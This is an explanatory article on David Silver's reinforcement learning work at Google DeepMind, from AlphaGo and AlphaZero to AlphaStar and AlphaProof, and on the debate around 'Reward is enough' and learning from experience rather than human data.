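# David Silver, Google DeepMind and learning from experience instead of human data

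## Reinforcement learning, human examples and the first AlphaGo

David Silver is a computer scientist who led work at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, on programs that play the board game Go. The best known, AlphaGo, beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 after training partly on records of human games. Its successors were trained without those records. This work raises the more general question of whether a system trained to reproduce human behaviour can exceed it, or must learn from the results of its own actions to do so. The question matters outside games because the language models behind today's chatbots are first trained to imitate human text.

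Silver completed a doctorate on computer Go at the University of Alberta in 2009. His supervisor, Richard Sutton, had laid the foundations of reinforcement learning with Andrew Barto. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to act in ways that get more reward. Sutton and Barto won the 2024 Turing Award for this work, which began in the 1980s (ACM, 2025). Silver worked full-time at DeepMind from 2013 until January 2026, then left to run a new company, Ineffable Intelligence, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*.

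Demis Hassabis, a friend of Silver's from Cambridge, co-founded DeepMind in 2010, helped to manage the AlphaGo project and later shared a Nobel Prize in Chemistry. He ran the laboratory until August 2026. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, he and Pichai announced his new posts as chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. He still leads the drug-design company Isomorphic Labs. He and Silver disagree about what language models lack, and Hassabis puts more weight on simulated worlds such as DeepMind's Genie.

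### The basic terms, on one Go board

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. In October 2015 AlphaGo played ten games against Fan Hui, the European champion. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) shows what each part of the program computed for one position from an informal game in that series, with AlphaGo playing Black and about to move. This section uses the same position to explain the vocabulary.

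The agent is the thing that chooses the actions, here the program playing Black. Its environment is everything that responds to those actions: the board, the rules and Fan Hui. Reward is the number the agent has to maximize over time. AlphaGo's reward was zero at every move until the end of the game, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. The immediate reward is therefore zero wherever Black plays in the Fan Hui position, so Black can't use it to choose a move. Black needs an estimate of the reward still to come, which is called the position's value. A policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action, which on this board means a percentage for every legal point.

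Imitation learning trains a policy on recorded human games by raising the probability it gives to the moves the humans played. If strong players facing similar boards mostly defend a corner, the policy will mostly defend the corner too. The training does not take into account whether the defence won the game.

Reinforcement learning trains the program on the results of games. In self-play, the program plays both colours to the end of the game, and the training procedure then makes the winner's moves more probable and the loser's less probable. A single result is a crude measure of each move, since a lost game may contain a hundred good moves and one terrible one, so the method averages over a great many games.

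During play, the program uses tree search to choose a move. It tries a move on an internal copy of the board, then a reply, then an answer to that reply, and compares the positions that different branches lead to. A Go player has about 250 legal moves a turn, and a game lasts about 150 turns (the figures for chess are roughly 35 and 80), so no computer can follow every branch. A policy narrows the search by picking out the few moves worth trying, and a value estimate makes it shallower by letting the program stop partway along a branch and evaluate the position there.

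### Human text and human ratings in language models

A language model also has a policy, for choosing words instead of points on a board. In pre-training, it learns to predict the next word in vast amounts of mostly human text, which is a form of imitation learning. Developers then adjust the model with some reinforcement learning. Often people judge its answers, sometimes with just a thumbs up or thumbs down, and training makes the kinds of answer they liked more likely.

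Both stages depend on what people know, as Kahn points out. The text records human knowledge, and the raters apply it. In Go, the rules determine who has won, whatever anyone thinks of the moves. But a rater's thumbs up is an opinion, and a rater who can't see why an odd answer is right may well mark it down.

### How the 2016 AlphaGo learned

AlphaGo combined human examples with reinforcement learning. Silver and colleagues began with 29.4 million positions from 160,000 human games. The games were played on the KGS Go Server, an online playing site, by players in its upper ranks, 6 to 9 dan. The team set aside a million positions for testing and spent about three weeks training a 13-layer neural network to imitate the human moves in the rest. The network picked the human's move in 57.0% of the test positions, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier result from another group.

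They also trained a cruder "rollout" policy on 8 million positions from a second server, Tygem. It matched the human move only 24.2% of the time, but it took 2 microseconds to choose a move, compared with 3 milliseconds for the network. The rollout policy was therefore fast enough to play games to the end during a search.

Next came refinement by self-play. The team copied the imitation policy's weights into a new network and set it to play against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, so that it would not learn to beat only its current self. The change from imitation to reinforcement learning is small on paper. In imitation, each training step moves the weights $\sigma$ in the direction

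$$\Delta\sigma \propto \frac{\partial \log p_\sigma(a \mid s)}{\partial \sigma}$$

where $a$ is the move that a human chose in position $s$, and $p_\sigma(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the policy gives it. In self-play the step for the new network's weights $\rho$ is

$$\Delta\rho \propto z_t \, \frac{\partial \log p_\rho(a_t \mid s_t)}{\partial \rho}$$

where $a_t$ is now the program's own move at turn $t$, and $z_t$ is +1 if the player who made it went on to win and −1 if that player lost. The factor $z_t$ is where the results of the program's own actions come in.

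One day of this training, about 1.28 million games, produced a policy that won more than 80% of its games against the imitation policy. Without search, the refined policy also won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program, which ran 100,000 simulations per move. An earlier network trained only by imitation had won 11% of its games against Pachi.

The value network, which estimates who will win from a given position, was harder to train. The team first trained it on the human games, and it memorised them. Successive positions in a game differ by one stone and share a single result, so 160,000 games provide only 160,000 separate results to learn from. The mean squared error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on games the network had not seen. The team then had the refined policy generate more than 30 million games and took just one position from each. The errors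 on training and unseen games were now nearly equal, at 0.226 and 0.234. Experience had an advantage over human data here partly because the program could generate as many new games as computing time allowed.

Even these games relied partly on human play, because the imitation policy picked the moves in each one up to a randomly chosen turn. The next move was random, and the refined policy then played to the end.

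The search put the pieces together. From the Fan Hui position, AlphaGo repeatedly followed a line of play down the tree, at each step taking the move with the highest total of

$$Q(s,a) + u(s,a), \qquad u(s,a) \propto \frac{P(s,a)}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

Here $Q$ is the average evaluation of the positions the search has reached through that move, $P$ is the probability a policy gives the move in advance, and $N$ is the number of times the search has tried it. The search mostly follows $P$ at first, but as visits increase, the bonus $u$ shrinks and the choice depends mostly on $Q$. At the end of each line, AlphaGo evaluated the position with the value network and by letting the rollout policy finish the game, then averaged the two results. After many lines, it played the move it had visited most. The search also produced an expected continuation. Fan Hui once replied with a different move from the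 one AlphaGo had predicted, but in commentary after the game he preferred the predicted move.

### Why the weaker policy searched better

Silver and colleagues found that AlphaGo played better when the imitation policy supplied $P$ than when the refined policy did, even though the refined policy beat the imitation policy four times out of five. They attributed this to people choosing "a diverse beam of promising moves", whereas reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one.

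The formula makes this plausible. A move with a tiny $P$ gets a tiny bonus, so the search may hardly explore it. If a policy puts nearly all its probability on one move and that move is wrong, the search has little chance of correcting the mistake. A policy learned from thousands of different players spreads its probability over more moves. But the paper qualifies this explanation with "presumably" and describes no experiment that separates diversity from the other differences between the two networks.

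AlphaGo's value network, which estimated who was winning, worked better when it learned from the refined policy's self-play games than when it was based on the imitation policy. Human examples were still the better guide to which moves to consider.

The team also tested AlphaGo with parts removed and rated each version on the Elo scale, where a 230-point lead means winning about 79% of games. The AlphaGo versions below ran on a single machine.

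| Player | Source of its training data | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| Full AlphaGo | Human games and self-play | 2,890 |
| AlphaGo without the value network | Human games only | 2,416 |
| AlphaGo without rollouts | Human games and self-play | 2,177 |
| Imitation policy alone, no search | Human games only | 1,517 |
| Fan Hui | | 2,908 |
| Crazy Stone, a leading commercial program | | 1,929 |
| Pachi | | 1,298 |

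The network trained only by imitation seems to have been weaker than the players it imitated. It learned only from games by players of 6 dan or above, but its rating lies between those of Pachi, which had reached 2 dan on KGS, and Crazy Stone, which had reached 6 dan. The comparison is rough, since the version of a program that earned a rank online may not be the one that played in the tournament. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) likewise write that imitation learning predicts human moves well but may not match expert strength. In chess and Go, they added a search with a penalty for departing too far from the imitation policy, which made play stronger and also predicted human moves more accurately. Perhaps this is because strong players look ahead, which a network without search can only approximate.

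The version without a value network used nothing learned from self-play, yet it rated almost 500 points above Crazy Stone. A good part of AlphaGo's advantage over plain imitation therefore came from search. Search went beyond imitation by checking humanlike moves against their consequences, since every rollout ended in a win or a loss under the rules of Go. This was possible because the rules let the program simulate the game exactly. Adding the value network brought another 474 points, and the full program won at least 95% of its games against the other variants.

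### The match with Lee Sedol

The version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui 5–0 in their formal match ran on many machines, with 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics processors. In March 2016, a later version beat Lee Sedol 4–1. Lee was a much stronger player than Fan and held the top professional rank, 9 dan, but this AlphaGo was also much stronger than the one in the 2016 paper.

In the second game, AlphaGo's move 37 looked like a mistake to the experts commenting on it, but it later proved to be a key to the win. Kahn uses the move to explain the objection to human ratings, arguing that if those experts had scored AlphaGo's moves during training, they might have taught it not to play this one. The 4–1 score is better evidence than this single move that the program had gone beyond its examples. Lee's one win, in the fourth game, depended on move 78, which AlphaGo had not rated as likely.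 Any search that relies on a policy to decide which moves to examine can be expected to fail in this way sometimes.

AlphaGo had surpassed the players in its training data, but much of the system still drew on their games. Human moves shaped the rollouts, the starting weights for self-play, the openings in the value network's training set and the policy that guided the search. The programmers had also added some Go knowledge by hand, including an input that indicated whether a ladder, a common capturing sequence, would succeed. Every variant in the tournament drew on human games somewhere, so the results could not show whether AlphaGo needed them or had only learned faster with them. DeepMind tested that directly with its next system, AlphaGo Zero, which started without any human games.

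## How AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero learned without human games

AlphaGo Zero started with random weights in its neural network and learned only from games against itself. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes a first training run of three days and 4.9 million games. After 36 hours, the program was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol, which DeepMind had trained over several months.

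The network's only inputs are the stones on the board, now and over the previous seven turns, and whose turn it is. It outputs a probability for every move, written $\mathbf{p}$, and a value $v$ between −1 and +1 for the player about to move. Unlike the 2016 program, AlphaGo Zero had no separate value network, no rollouts and no hand-made inputs.

### The training loop

The network starts with random weights, so both of its outputs are meaningless and the first games are close to random. But every game of Go still ends with a winner, so the results carry a little information about which positions tend to win, even when both sides play terribly. Training on these results makes the value estimates slightly better than chance. A search that uses those estimates picks slightly better moves, and the next games provide slightly better training data.

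The loop has four parts:

1. The best network so far plays 25,000 games against itself. Before each move it runs a tree search of 1,600 simulations, which takes about 0.4 seconds.
2. For each position, the program stores $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, the move probabilities that come out of the search. When the game ends it adds the result $z$, which is +1 if the player to move in that position won and −1 if that player lost.
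3. Training adjusts the network so that $\mathbf{p}$ moves closer to $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ and $v$ moves closer to $z$, using positions from the latest 500,000 games.
4. The adjusted network plays 400 games against the best one so far. If it wins more than 55% of them, it takes over and generates the next games.

Self-play training in the 2016 version of AlphaGo made all the winner's moves more probable, including blunders. AlphaGo Zero instead trains its move probabilities on the results of its search, which compares alternative moves in each position. It uses the result of the game only to train its value estimate, which predicts who will win.

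At each step down the tree, the search takes the move with the highest total of

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

$Q$, $P$ and $N$ are the same quantities as in the 2016 search. The sum counts the visits to all moves from the position, so the bonus for a neglected move slowly grows. The constant $c$ sets how much the search explores.

Suppose that $c = 1$ and that only two moves matter. The network gives move A a probability of 0.8 and move B 0.2. After 100 simulations the search has visited A 90 times, with an average value of 0.10, and B 10 times, with an average of 0.30. Their totals are

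$$\text{A: } 0.10 + 0.8 \times \frac{10}{91} \approx 0.19 \qquad \text{B: } 0.30 + 0.2 \times \frac{10}{11} \approx 0.48$$

The search tries B next. If the two averages stayed the same, it would choose B about 470 times in a row before going back to A. After 1,600 simulations, B would have roughly 1,445 visits and A would have 155. If the search found a strong reply to B, B's average would drop and A would get more visits.

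During the first 30 moves of a game, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ is simply each move's share of the visits, here about 0.9 for B and 0.1 for A. That is nearly the reverse of what the network proposed. Training then reduces the loss

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term is the squared error in the value, which is 0.81 if $v$ was 0.1 and the player to move won. The middle term measures the mismatch between the network's move probabilities and the search's. In this example it is about 1.47, and it would fall to 0.33 if the network matched the search exactly. The last term, with a different constant $c$, penalises large weights $\theta$, which makes memorising less likely. After training on this position, the network gives B a higher probability, and a later search from the same position can spend more of its simulations looking further ahead.

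The 2016 AlphaGo searched better with a policy learned from people, perhaps because people's choices are more varied. AlphaGo Zero used randomness to vary its play. For the first 30 moves of each game, it picked moves at random, in proportion to how often its search had visited them. It also mixed 25% random noise into the network's move probabilities at the start of each search, so that any legal move might be tried.

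After three hours of training, the program captured stones greedily, much like a human beginner. By 19 hours, its games showed the basics of territory and of keeping groups of stones alive. It rediscovered corner sequences that professionals use and later preferred variants that nobody had known. It learned ladders surprisingly late, though human beginners learn them early and the programmers had supplied them as an input in 2016.

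### What the wins over human-trained programs show

AlphaGo Zero beat three programs that had learned from human games, but two of these opponents differed from it in more than their data.

Elo ratings help show how much the other differences could matter. A player rated $d$ points above an opponent should score about $1/(1+10^{-d/400})$ of the available points. In a tournament at five seconds a move, a larger AlphaGo Zero that had trained for 40 days rated 5,185, while the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol rated 3,739. AlphaGo Zero's network rated 3,055 without search, so looking ahead during play added over 2,100 points even after the 40 days of training.

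After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee, the version that had played Lee Sedol, 100–0. It ran on one machine with four TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks, while AlphaGo Lee used 48. But Silver and colleagues found that much of the improvement could come from the network's design, by training different designs on the same 2 million self-play games. A residual network, in which each block of layers adds its output to its input, gained over 600 Elo points on the older type. Combining moves and values in a single network gained about 600 more. If those gains add up, a 1,200-point lead means losing about one game in a thousand. A better design could therefore have produced a score close to 100–0 by itself, so the result is poor evidence about the effect of human data.

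To compare human games with self-play as training data, the team trained a network of AlphaGo Zero's design to imitate amateur games from KGS. It predicted 54.3% of moves in a separate set of professional games, compared with 49.0% for the self-taught network. Yet the self-taught player was beating the human-trained one within 24 hours of training. This is good evidence that predicting human moves and winning are different skills, and that self-play alone can beat imitation alone.

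Even so, the two networks' training differed in more than who had played the games. Self-play supplied millions of games, and the search could assign probability to several good moves in a position, whereas each position from a human game came with only the move the player chose. The imitation network also got no self-play training afterwards, so the experiment can't show whether starting from human games would have helped.

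AlphaGo Master began by imitating human games, then used the same kind of network, search and reinforcement learning as AlphaGo Zero. In January 2017 it beat top professionals 60–0 online, so starting from human games did not limit it to human strength. A version of AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days beat Master 89–11. Master might have been held back by its start from human games, but also by its handcrafted inputs or its rollouts, which AlphaGo Zero did not use.

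The results show that Go programs do not need human games to become superhuman, but not that the games do lasting harm. The most useful missing experiment would train AlphaGo Zero on human games first and change nothing else. In *AlphaGo Zero* (2017), Silver and Hassabis said the program was more powerful because it was "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". This plausibly explains its win over Master, but the match did not test that explanation separately.

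### AlphaZero in chess, shogi and Go

AlphaZero applied nearly the same method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess in which players can return captured pieces to the board as their own. The designers allowed for draws and stopped using the symmetry of the Go board, which had given AlphaGo Zero eight versions of every position. They also dropped the 400-game test, so the newest network always generated the next games. They trained a separate network for each type of game, with almost identical settings.

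Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018), in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, report these results:

| Game | Opponent | AlphaZero's result | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 155 wins, 839 draws, 6 losses | 9 hours |
| Shogi | Elmo | Won 91.2% of games | 12 hours |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero, three-day version | Won 61% of games | 13 days |

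AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, with 5,000 TPUs generating games during that time. A single TPU would have needed more than two years to do the same amount of work.

Unlike the human-trained Go programs, Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, relied on human knowledge that its programmers and strong players had built into its evaluation rules and search shortcuts. The chess result is therefore evidence that self-play can replace handcrafted knowledge, and has less to do with imitating human games. AlphaZero examined only 60,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million. It also found the common human openings by itself and played them often.

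*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver et al., 2017) reported that AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none in its first match against Stockfish, played at one minute a move. Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original developers, objected to the conditions in comments that Doggers published in *AlphaZero Chess*. He said that the fixed time per move prevented Stockfish from spending longer on critical positions. He also said that the version was a year old and that its hash tables, which store positions it has already analysed, were far too small for the number of search threads. He expected many more draws under normal conditions.

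The 1,000-game match in the 2018 paper dealt with most of this. Each side had three hours plus 15 seconds a move and could divide the time as it liked. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, Stockfish had 32 gigabytes of hash tables, up from 1, and tables of solved endgames. AlphaZero won 574.5 to 425.5, as McGourty (2018) reported in *AlphaZero really is that good*. It also won matches against a newer version of Stockfish and one with a strong opening book.

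Romstad was right about the draws, which rose from 72% to 84%, while AlphaZero's share of the points fell from 64% to 57%. The settings may well have accounted for some of the original margin, though DeepMind had also updated AlphaZero. The hardware was still hard to compare because Stockfish could not use TPUs. But AlphaZero won even with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time, so it is difficult to attribute the whole result to faster chips.

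### What people still supplied

AlphaZero used no human games, but its developers gave it the rules. The program could use them as a perfect simulator to determine which moves were legal, what position each move would produce, when the game was over and who had won. AlphaGo Zero, which also had the rules, ran 1,600 simulations for every move of 4.9 million games. At 150 moves a game, that is about a trillion simulated lines of play, with no errors about the effect of any move. MuZero, a later DeepMind program, learned to predict what it needed for its search instead of using the rules to simulate moves.

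The researchers made other choices to suit the games. They gave the network a grid structure to match the board and took its general design from image recognition. They scaled the exploration noise to the usual number of legal moves and ended very long games by a fixed rule. For Go, they used Tromp-Taylor scoring in training because human scoring is not well defined when play stops before the borders of territory are settled.

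Board games also give even a beginner a clear reward. Two Go players choosing moves at random will still produce a winner every time. Many tasks offer beginners no such reward, and DeepMind's later work on a video game and on mathematics relied on human data to get started.

### AlphaStar and the human replays

StarCraft II is a video game in which players gather resources, construct buildings and command armies in real time, without seeing most of what the opponent is doing. A player has about $10^{26}$ possible actions at each step, and a game involves thousands of steps. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the game, chose its actions without tree search.

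Before any reinforcement learning, AlphaStar was trained to imitate 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. The designers then set up a league of agents that played one another and earlier copies of themselves. Some agents were trained to find weaknesses in the others, because ordinary self-play can cycle between strategies when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The reward depended only on who won, as in Go.

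Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, tested what the human data contributed. They used one map and one match-up among the game's three races, and limited each training run to 10 billion steps.

| Agent | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with no human data | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning starting from the imitation policy | 1,020 |
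| The same, with a penalty for departing from that policy | 1,400 |
| The same, also using strategies from human games | 1,540 |
| The game's built-in "very easy" bot | 418 |
| The game's built-in "elite" bot | 603 |

Without human data, the agent was worse than the easiest built-in opponent that plays. Vinyals and colleagues explain this with the example of flying units. An agent that has learned to fight on the ground will play worse if it builds aircraft and uses them badly, so training discourages building them. The agent would have to stumble on a long, precise sequence of actions to discover that aircraft are useful, and random variation is very unlikely to produce one.

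Training further from a human start added only 84 points over imitation alone. Keeping the agent close to the human policy throughout training added another 380. Human data seems to have been most useful as a continuing guide to what was worth trying, since without it an agent could drift away from good strategies before learning to use them. The result is specific to these methods and this training budget, so it does not prove that StarCraft requires human replays, but it does show that adding self-play was not enough to carry AlphaGo Zero's success without human games over to a harder game.

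Reinforcement learning still made a large difference. On the public game server, agents trained only by imitation ranked above 84% of human players, while the final AlphaStar agents ranked above 99.8%.

### AlphaProof and human-written mathematics

Like AlphaZero, AlphaProof combines a neural network with tree search, but it proves theorems instead of playing games. In *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) used Lean, a computer language for writing proofs that a program can check. A position is a list of what the prover may assume and what it still has to show. A move is a tactic, a command that carries out one step of the proof. Lean serves as the rules of the game, either rejecting the tactic or returning the new position.

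Each tactic earns a reward of −1, which encourages short proofs. An unbranched proof of five tactics earns −5, and one of twelve earns −12. If a tactic splits the problem into separate parts, only the longest branch counts. Lean accepts a proof only when every step is valid, so nobody has to judge whether it is convincing.

However, people supplied much more than the rules. The network first learned to predict about 300 billion tokens (words and pieces of words) of code and mathematical text. It then imitated roughly 300,000 steps from human-written proofs in Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean. A network with random weights would hardly ever write a valid tactic, let alone a complete proof, so it would have almost no successes to learn from.

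AlphaProof also needed a supply of problems, because mathematics has no equivalent of the empty Go board, from which self-play can reach every other position. The team collected about a million problems that people had written in ordinary language, and a language model translated them into some 80 million Lean statements. One problem could yield many versions, and even a mistranslation was useful because AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove the resulting statement. AlphaProof learned from its own successful attempts and came to do far better on unseen problems than the network trained only by imitation.

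At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, experts translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand. For questions that asked for an answer as well as a proof, Google's Gemini model suggested hundreds of candidates, and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones. AlphaProof solved three of the five problems, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. Another DeepMind system solved a geometry problem, bringing the total to 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal score.

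AlphaProof took two to three days to find each of its three solutions, far longer than contestants get. During that time it generated variants of the problem, such as simpler or more general versions, and trained on them before returning to the original. Hubert and colleagues found that this training raised the share of past Olympiad problems solved from 43.7% with search alone to 58.3%, but it used 500 TPU-days per problem, compared with 12 TPU-hours for search alone.

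## The claims of "Reward Is Enough" and "Welcome to the Era of Experience"

AlphaZero became good at openings, tactics and endgames by pursuing a single reward for winning. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposed that intelligence in general could arise the same way. It argued that an agent maximising one reward in a rich enough environment would develop perception, language, social skill and the other abilities that make up intelligence, because it would need them to get the reward. Richard Sutton was one of the paper's four authors.

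"Reward Is Enough" gives the example of a squirrel whose reward is to avoid hunger. The squirrel has to recognise good nuts, handle them, choose where to bury them and remember the places later. It may also have to bluff about where the nuts are, so that other squirrels don't steal them. It needs no separate reward for perception, memory or social skill. The paper argues that many other rewards would work as well. An agent that got +1 for every round pebble it collected might study tides, use tools, persuade people to help and found a pebble-collecting company.

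Herbert Roitblat objected in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) that the hypothesis is "so vague as to be almost meaningless" and rests on repeated assertion. He has a point. If an environment gives high reward only to agents that can remember things, any agent with a high reward can remember things. That is true almost by definition, so examples about squirrels do little to confirm it.

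Silver and colleagues separate their hypothesis from the question of whether an agent can learn these abilities in practice. The hypothesis describes what a successful reward-maximiser would be able to do, even if it needs algorithms that nobody has discovered yet. They also conjecture that powerful reinforcement learning agents would acquire the abilities by trial and error. They don't guarantee that this would take a feasible amount of experience, and they accept that learning will fail in some artificial environments.

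In principle, AlphaStar's reward for winning at StarCraft was enough to favour expert play over bad play. But in DeepMind's test, the agent stayed very weak when it trained without human replays.

The 2021 hypothesis allows agents to learn from human data. Silver and colleagues count teachers, libraries and other agents as parts of the environment, so by their definition a baby watching its mother and an agent reading books are both learning from experience. They also allow for innate knowledge, since a newborn gazelle may have to run from a lion before it has had time to learn. But they reject a fixed set of recordings as the only source of learning. They point out that a large record of squirrels gathering nuts is unlikely to show how to build a nut harvester.

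### Can one number express every goal?

In the 2021 paper, the reward at each step is a single number, which can combine several objectives by giving each a weight. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, replied that weighted sums rule out some reasonable preferences. Suppose that a kitchen robot can spend the evening in three ways, and that its designer gives cleaning a weight $w$ between 0 and 1:

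| Evening | Cleaning score | Cooking score | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only clean | 10 | 0 | $10w$ |
| Only cook | 0 | 10 | $10(1-w)$ |
| Do some of each | 4 | 4 | 4 |

An owner who wants both a decent dinner and a usable kitchen every evening will prefer the last option. But whatever the weight, at least one of the other two options, cleaning alone or cooking alone, scores 5 or more, so the robot never does some of each. A reward equal to the lower of the two scores would fix this, since the options would then be worth 0, 0 and 4. The example therefore counts against weighted sums, but a single number can still work if it combines the objectives differently.

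Strict priorities are harder because, as Vamplew and colleagues point out, a single number can't represent a rule such as "safety first, and speed only to break ties". With a few fixed options, a large enough weight on safety would have the same effect. But if safety can vary by ever smaller amounts, an agent using any finite weight will at some point give up a little safety for enough speed.

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) found a different limit. Markov rewards, which depend only on the current situation and action, can't express some tasks, such as "always move in the same direction" on a grid when the agent's situation consists only of its position.

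A smaller version shows why. An agent visits two rooms in turn and presses a left or right button in each. Its task is to press different buttons, and either order will do. Let the rewards be $L_1$ and $R_1$ in the first room and $L_2$ and $R_2$ in the second. The two correct behaviours earn $L_1+R_2$ and $R_1+L_2$, and the two wrong ones earn $L_1+L_2$ and $R_1+R_2$. Each pair adds up to the same total,

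$$(L_1+R_2)+(R_1+L_2)=(L_1+L_2)+(R_1+R_2)$$

so the correct behaviours can't both earn more than both of the wrong ones.

The problem goes away if the agent's situation includes the button it pressed last, because the designer can then reward it for pressing the other one. Abel and colleagues left out rewards based on the whole history partly because the number of possible histories grows so quickly that learning from them becomes difficult. They drew tasks at random in small environments, most with four situations and three actions, and under nearly all the conditions they tried, they found some tasks that no Markov reward could express. Two of Abel's co-authors, Singh and Doina Precup, also co-wrote *Reward is enough*.

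Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly which goals a Markov reward can express. They describe a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories. Four of their five conditions are the standard axioms of rational choice, and one of these, continuity, rules out strict priorities. The fifth requires the value $u$ of a history to break down one step at a time:

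$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

Here $t$ is what happens first, $h$ is everything after it, $r$ is the reward and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 for the future. The four standard axioms are enough for an agent that remembers its whole history, because its reward can be the change in $u$ at each step.

These results mainly concern Sutton's older idea that rewards can express all goals. *Reward is enough* requires only that some reward can produce intelligence, and the pebble collector might become very intelligent even if nobody could write a reward for kindness. Vamplew and colleagues find that prospect alarming and compare the pebble collector to the paperclip maximiser, an imagined superintelligent system that uses up the world's resources to make paperclips.

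These critics accept that a single reward could produce knowledge, imitation and basic language, but doubt that it is enough for the full range of social behaviour or for adapting to new goals. They note that animals have many drives that work on different timescales, such as pain, which needs an immediate response, and hunger, which can wait. This evidence is ambiguous, because they also say that evolution produced those drives by optimising only reproductive success. Their practical argument is stronger. Designers who know that several things matter can track each one separately, and the agent can then adjust quickly when priorities change, whereas an agent that has only seen the total reward has to relearn what contributed to it.

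### The 2025 argument about human data

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, applied this view to language models. They argue that developers have used, or soon will use, most of the high-quality human data that could still improve a strong model. New theorems and scientific discoveries aren't in the data because nobody has made them yet. The experience an agent generates can keep getting better as the agent improves, which happened in AlphaGo Zero's training. Silver and Sutton also write that progress from imitation alone is "demonstrably slowing", but they give no figures.

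"Welcome to the Era of Experience" mainly makes the fairly cautious claim that imitation "in isolation" has not produced superhuman intelligence in many important areas and probably can't. It also makes the stronger claim that systems trained with human-centred reinforcement learning can't go beyond existing human knowledge. That seems too strong, because people can often recognise a good answer they couldn't have thought of themselves. Human ratings can therefore reward some new ideas, though not all.

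"Welcome to the Era of Experience" offers two mathematical systems as early examples, AlphaProof and DeepSeek's R1 language model, and both started from human data. For AlphaProof, the paper mentions about a hundred thousand human proofs, followed by a hundred million that the system generated. It leaves out AlphaProof's pre-training on code and mathematical text and the human-written problems that AlphaProof practised on.

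In October 2026, OpenAI published a proof by its models of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. No human proof existed for the models to copy, so this is the kind of discovery that Silver and Sutton said human data could not contain. Whether the proof supports or undermines their argument depends on how OpenAI trained the models. A proof by a system trained only to imitate text would be strong evidence against their argument. OpenAI's earlier o1 model combined pre-training on human text with reinforcement learning on its own chains of reasoning. If the 2026 models learned the same way, the proof fits the claim that imitation alone is not enough. It would also show that a system that starts from human text can still find new mathematics. To separate the effects of pre-training and reinforcement learning, OpenAI would have to give the same problem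 to a version of the models without the reinforcement learning.

Silver and Sutton expect future agents to learn in long streams of experience, whereas most chatbots carry little over from one conversation to the next. An agent that learns this way could follow someone's health or language learning for years and take steps that pay off only much later. It would also do more than exchange text with people. A scientific agent might run code, point a telescope or control a robotic arm in a laboratory, then learn from the results.

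Its rewards would be grounded, meaning that they would come from the consequences of its actions. Silver and Sutton use a cake as an example. If someone eats the cake and reports that it tasted good, that feedback is grounded, even though it comes from a person, because it measures a consequence. An expert's score for a recipe that nobody has baked yet is not grounded, because it is an opinion given in advance. Silver and Sutton write in a footnote that "experience and human data are not exact opposites."

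Silver and Sutton also expect agents to find ways of reasoning that work better than human language. A system trained on the thinking of 5,000 years ago, they suggest, might have explained physical events by spirits, and one trained 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People replaced each set of ideas by testing them against the world. This is a good argument for experiments, but a weaker one for leaving out human knowledge, since Newton and later physicists also started from what other people had written.

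### A fitness reward with two levels

Self-play worked in games partly because the reward was clear. Silver and Sutton accept that real tasks have many possible rewards, most of them poorly defined, and propose a way to choose among them. For example, a user might ask an agent to "improve my fitness". A neural network combines measurements of the user's heart rate, sleep and steps into a single reward, and the agent learns to increase it. The user's feedback then adjusts the network.

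A simplified version, with made-up numbers, shows the two levels at work. Suppose that the network computes

$$r = w_1 \times \text{steps} + w_2 \times \text{sleep} + w_3 \times \text{heart}$$

where steps are in thousands a day, sleep is in hours a night and "heart" is the fall in resting heart rate in beats per minute. The weights start at 1, 0.5 and 1. The agent tries two plans:

| Plan | Steps | Sleep | Heart | Reward at first | Reward after feedback |
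|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long walks late at night | 14 | 5.5 | 2 | 18.75 | 32.5 |
| Shorter walks and an early bedtime | 9 | 8 | 3 | 16 | 36 |

At first, the agent recommends long walks late at night. After two weeks the user reports exhaustion, and the upper level raises the weight on sleep from 0.5 to 3. The early bedtime now earns more reward, so the agent changes its advice. The lower level learns from measurements every day, while the upper level needs only an occasional comment. Silver and Sutton hope that a small amount of human data can guide much more learning from experience in this way.

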